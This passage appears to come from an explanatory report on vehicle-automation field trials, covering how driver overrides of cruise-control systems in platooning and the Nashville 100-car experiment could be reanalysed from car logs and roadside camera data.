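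ENSEMBLE tested whether trucks from seven makers could platoon together using its shared system. If the project kept the trucks' radio messages, researchers could use them to find when a driver left the platoon and how each truck behind changed speed. They would also need records of pedal use to find drivers who braked briefly but stayed in the platoon.

### Reanalysing the recordings

Several of these trials recorded when control changed and how the cars behind moved, which is the data needed to study overrides.

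| Recordings | When control changed | Followers recorded | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road, run A | Planned, once | Every car, all driven manually | One event |
| Nashville rehearsal, 2021 | When drivers chose | The manual car behind each controlled one | Other cars can cut in between |
| Nashville, 100 cars, 2022 | Drivers' choice or automatic | All vehicles in view of the cameras | Waves also trigger disengagement |
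| Hungarian track test, 2019 | To prevent a possible crash | The rest of the line, on ACC | Few events, all urgent |

The data from the Hungarian runs by Ciuffo and colleagues are already public. Those are the only runs in the table in which the following cars used ACC. Stern and colleagues have also published their data. Lee and colleagues planned to release the car and camera recordings from the 2022 trial.

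Recent studies have used the Nashville cameras for other purposes. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) generated more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories from nine weeks of traffic in 2024. *On the Input Sensitivity of METANET Models* (2026) calibrated a traffic model with an hour of traffic from 30 November 2022, about two weeks after the trial. Neither set of recordings covers the trial, so they can't show the effect of its overrides. They could show how waves on this road normally grow without the fleet.

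To study the trial itself, researchers would start with the cars' own logs and find each moment when a controller switched off while the car stayed in its lane. Video from the cars' dashboard cameras could help distinguish a driver's choice from a disengagement caused by a cut-in or hard braking ahead. The researchers would then find the same car in the roadside recordings. Hayat and colleagues did this for their Toyota by aligning its log with its path on camera, which corrected for errors in its satellite position.

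The cameras also show the vehicles in front, which helps identify where a slowdown began. If the override started it, the controlled car slows first and the followers slow in turn. If a wave was already coming, the vehicles ahead slow before the controlled car does.

Many cases will involve both, so each override needs a comparison with similar moments when the controller stayed on. The vehicle ahead should have braked about as hard, from about the same speed and distance, on the same part of the road. This example uses invented numbers:

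| Drop in speed | Controller stayed on | Driver took over | Added by the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled car | 2.0 m/s | 5.0 m/s | 3.0 m/s |
| Third car behind | 2.5 m/s | 6.5 m/s | 4.0 m/s |

The third car slowed by 6.5 m/s, but the comparison shows that it would have slowed by 2.5 m/s even without the override. The extra slowing caused by the override grew from 3.0 to 4.0 m/s over three cars, or by about 10% per car.

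Matching can't account for something the driver saw that wasn't recorded, such as brake lights far ahead. The communication problems of 16 November might help with this. If the logs show that some controllers stopped because they didn't receive traffic information, those stoppages had little to do with the traffic. Comparing them with uninterrupted driving would give a cleaner estimate of the benefit followers lose when a controller stops, but it would not capture the braking that often comes with an override.

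There could be enough overrides for a useful analysis. The planners first estimated that a loop would take 42 minutes. At that rate, 100 cars would pass the cameras about 143 times an hour in total. If drivers averaged one override per pass, a two-hour session would produce nearly 290. But many would happen in the same few traffic waves, so they would provide less information than 290 independent events.

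The camera data should also be more reliable for how much speed each follower lost than for how hard it braked. The system tracks each vehicle in at least ten separate pieces along the 4.2-mile (6.8 km) section, then joins the pieces and smooths the result into a physically possible path, which can flatten a short, sharp burst of braking. The cars' own logs would be a better guide to the first second or two after a driver took over.
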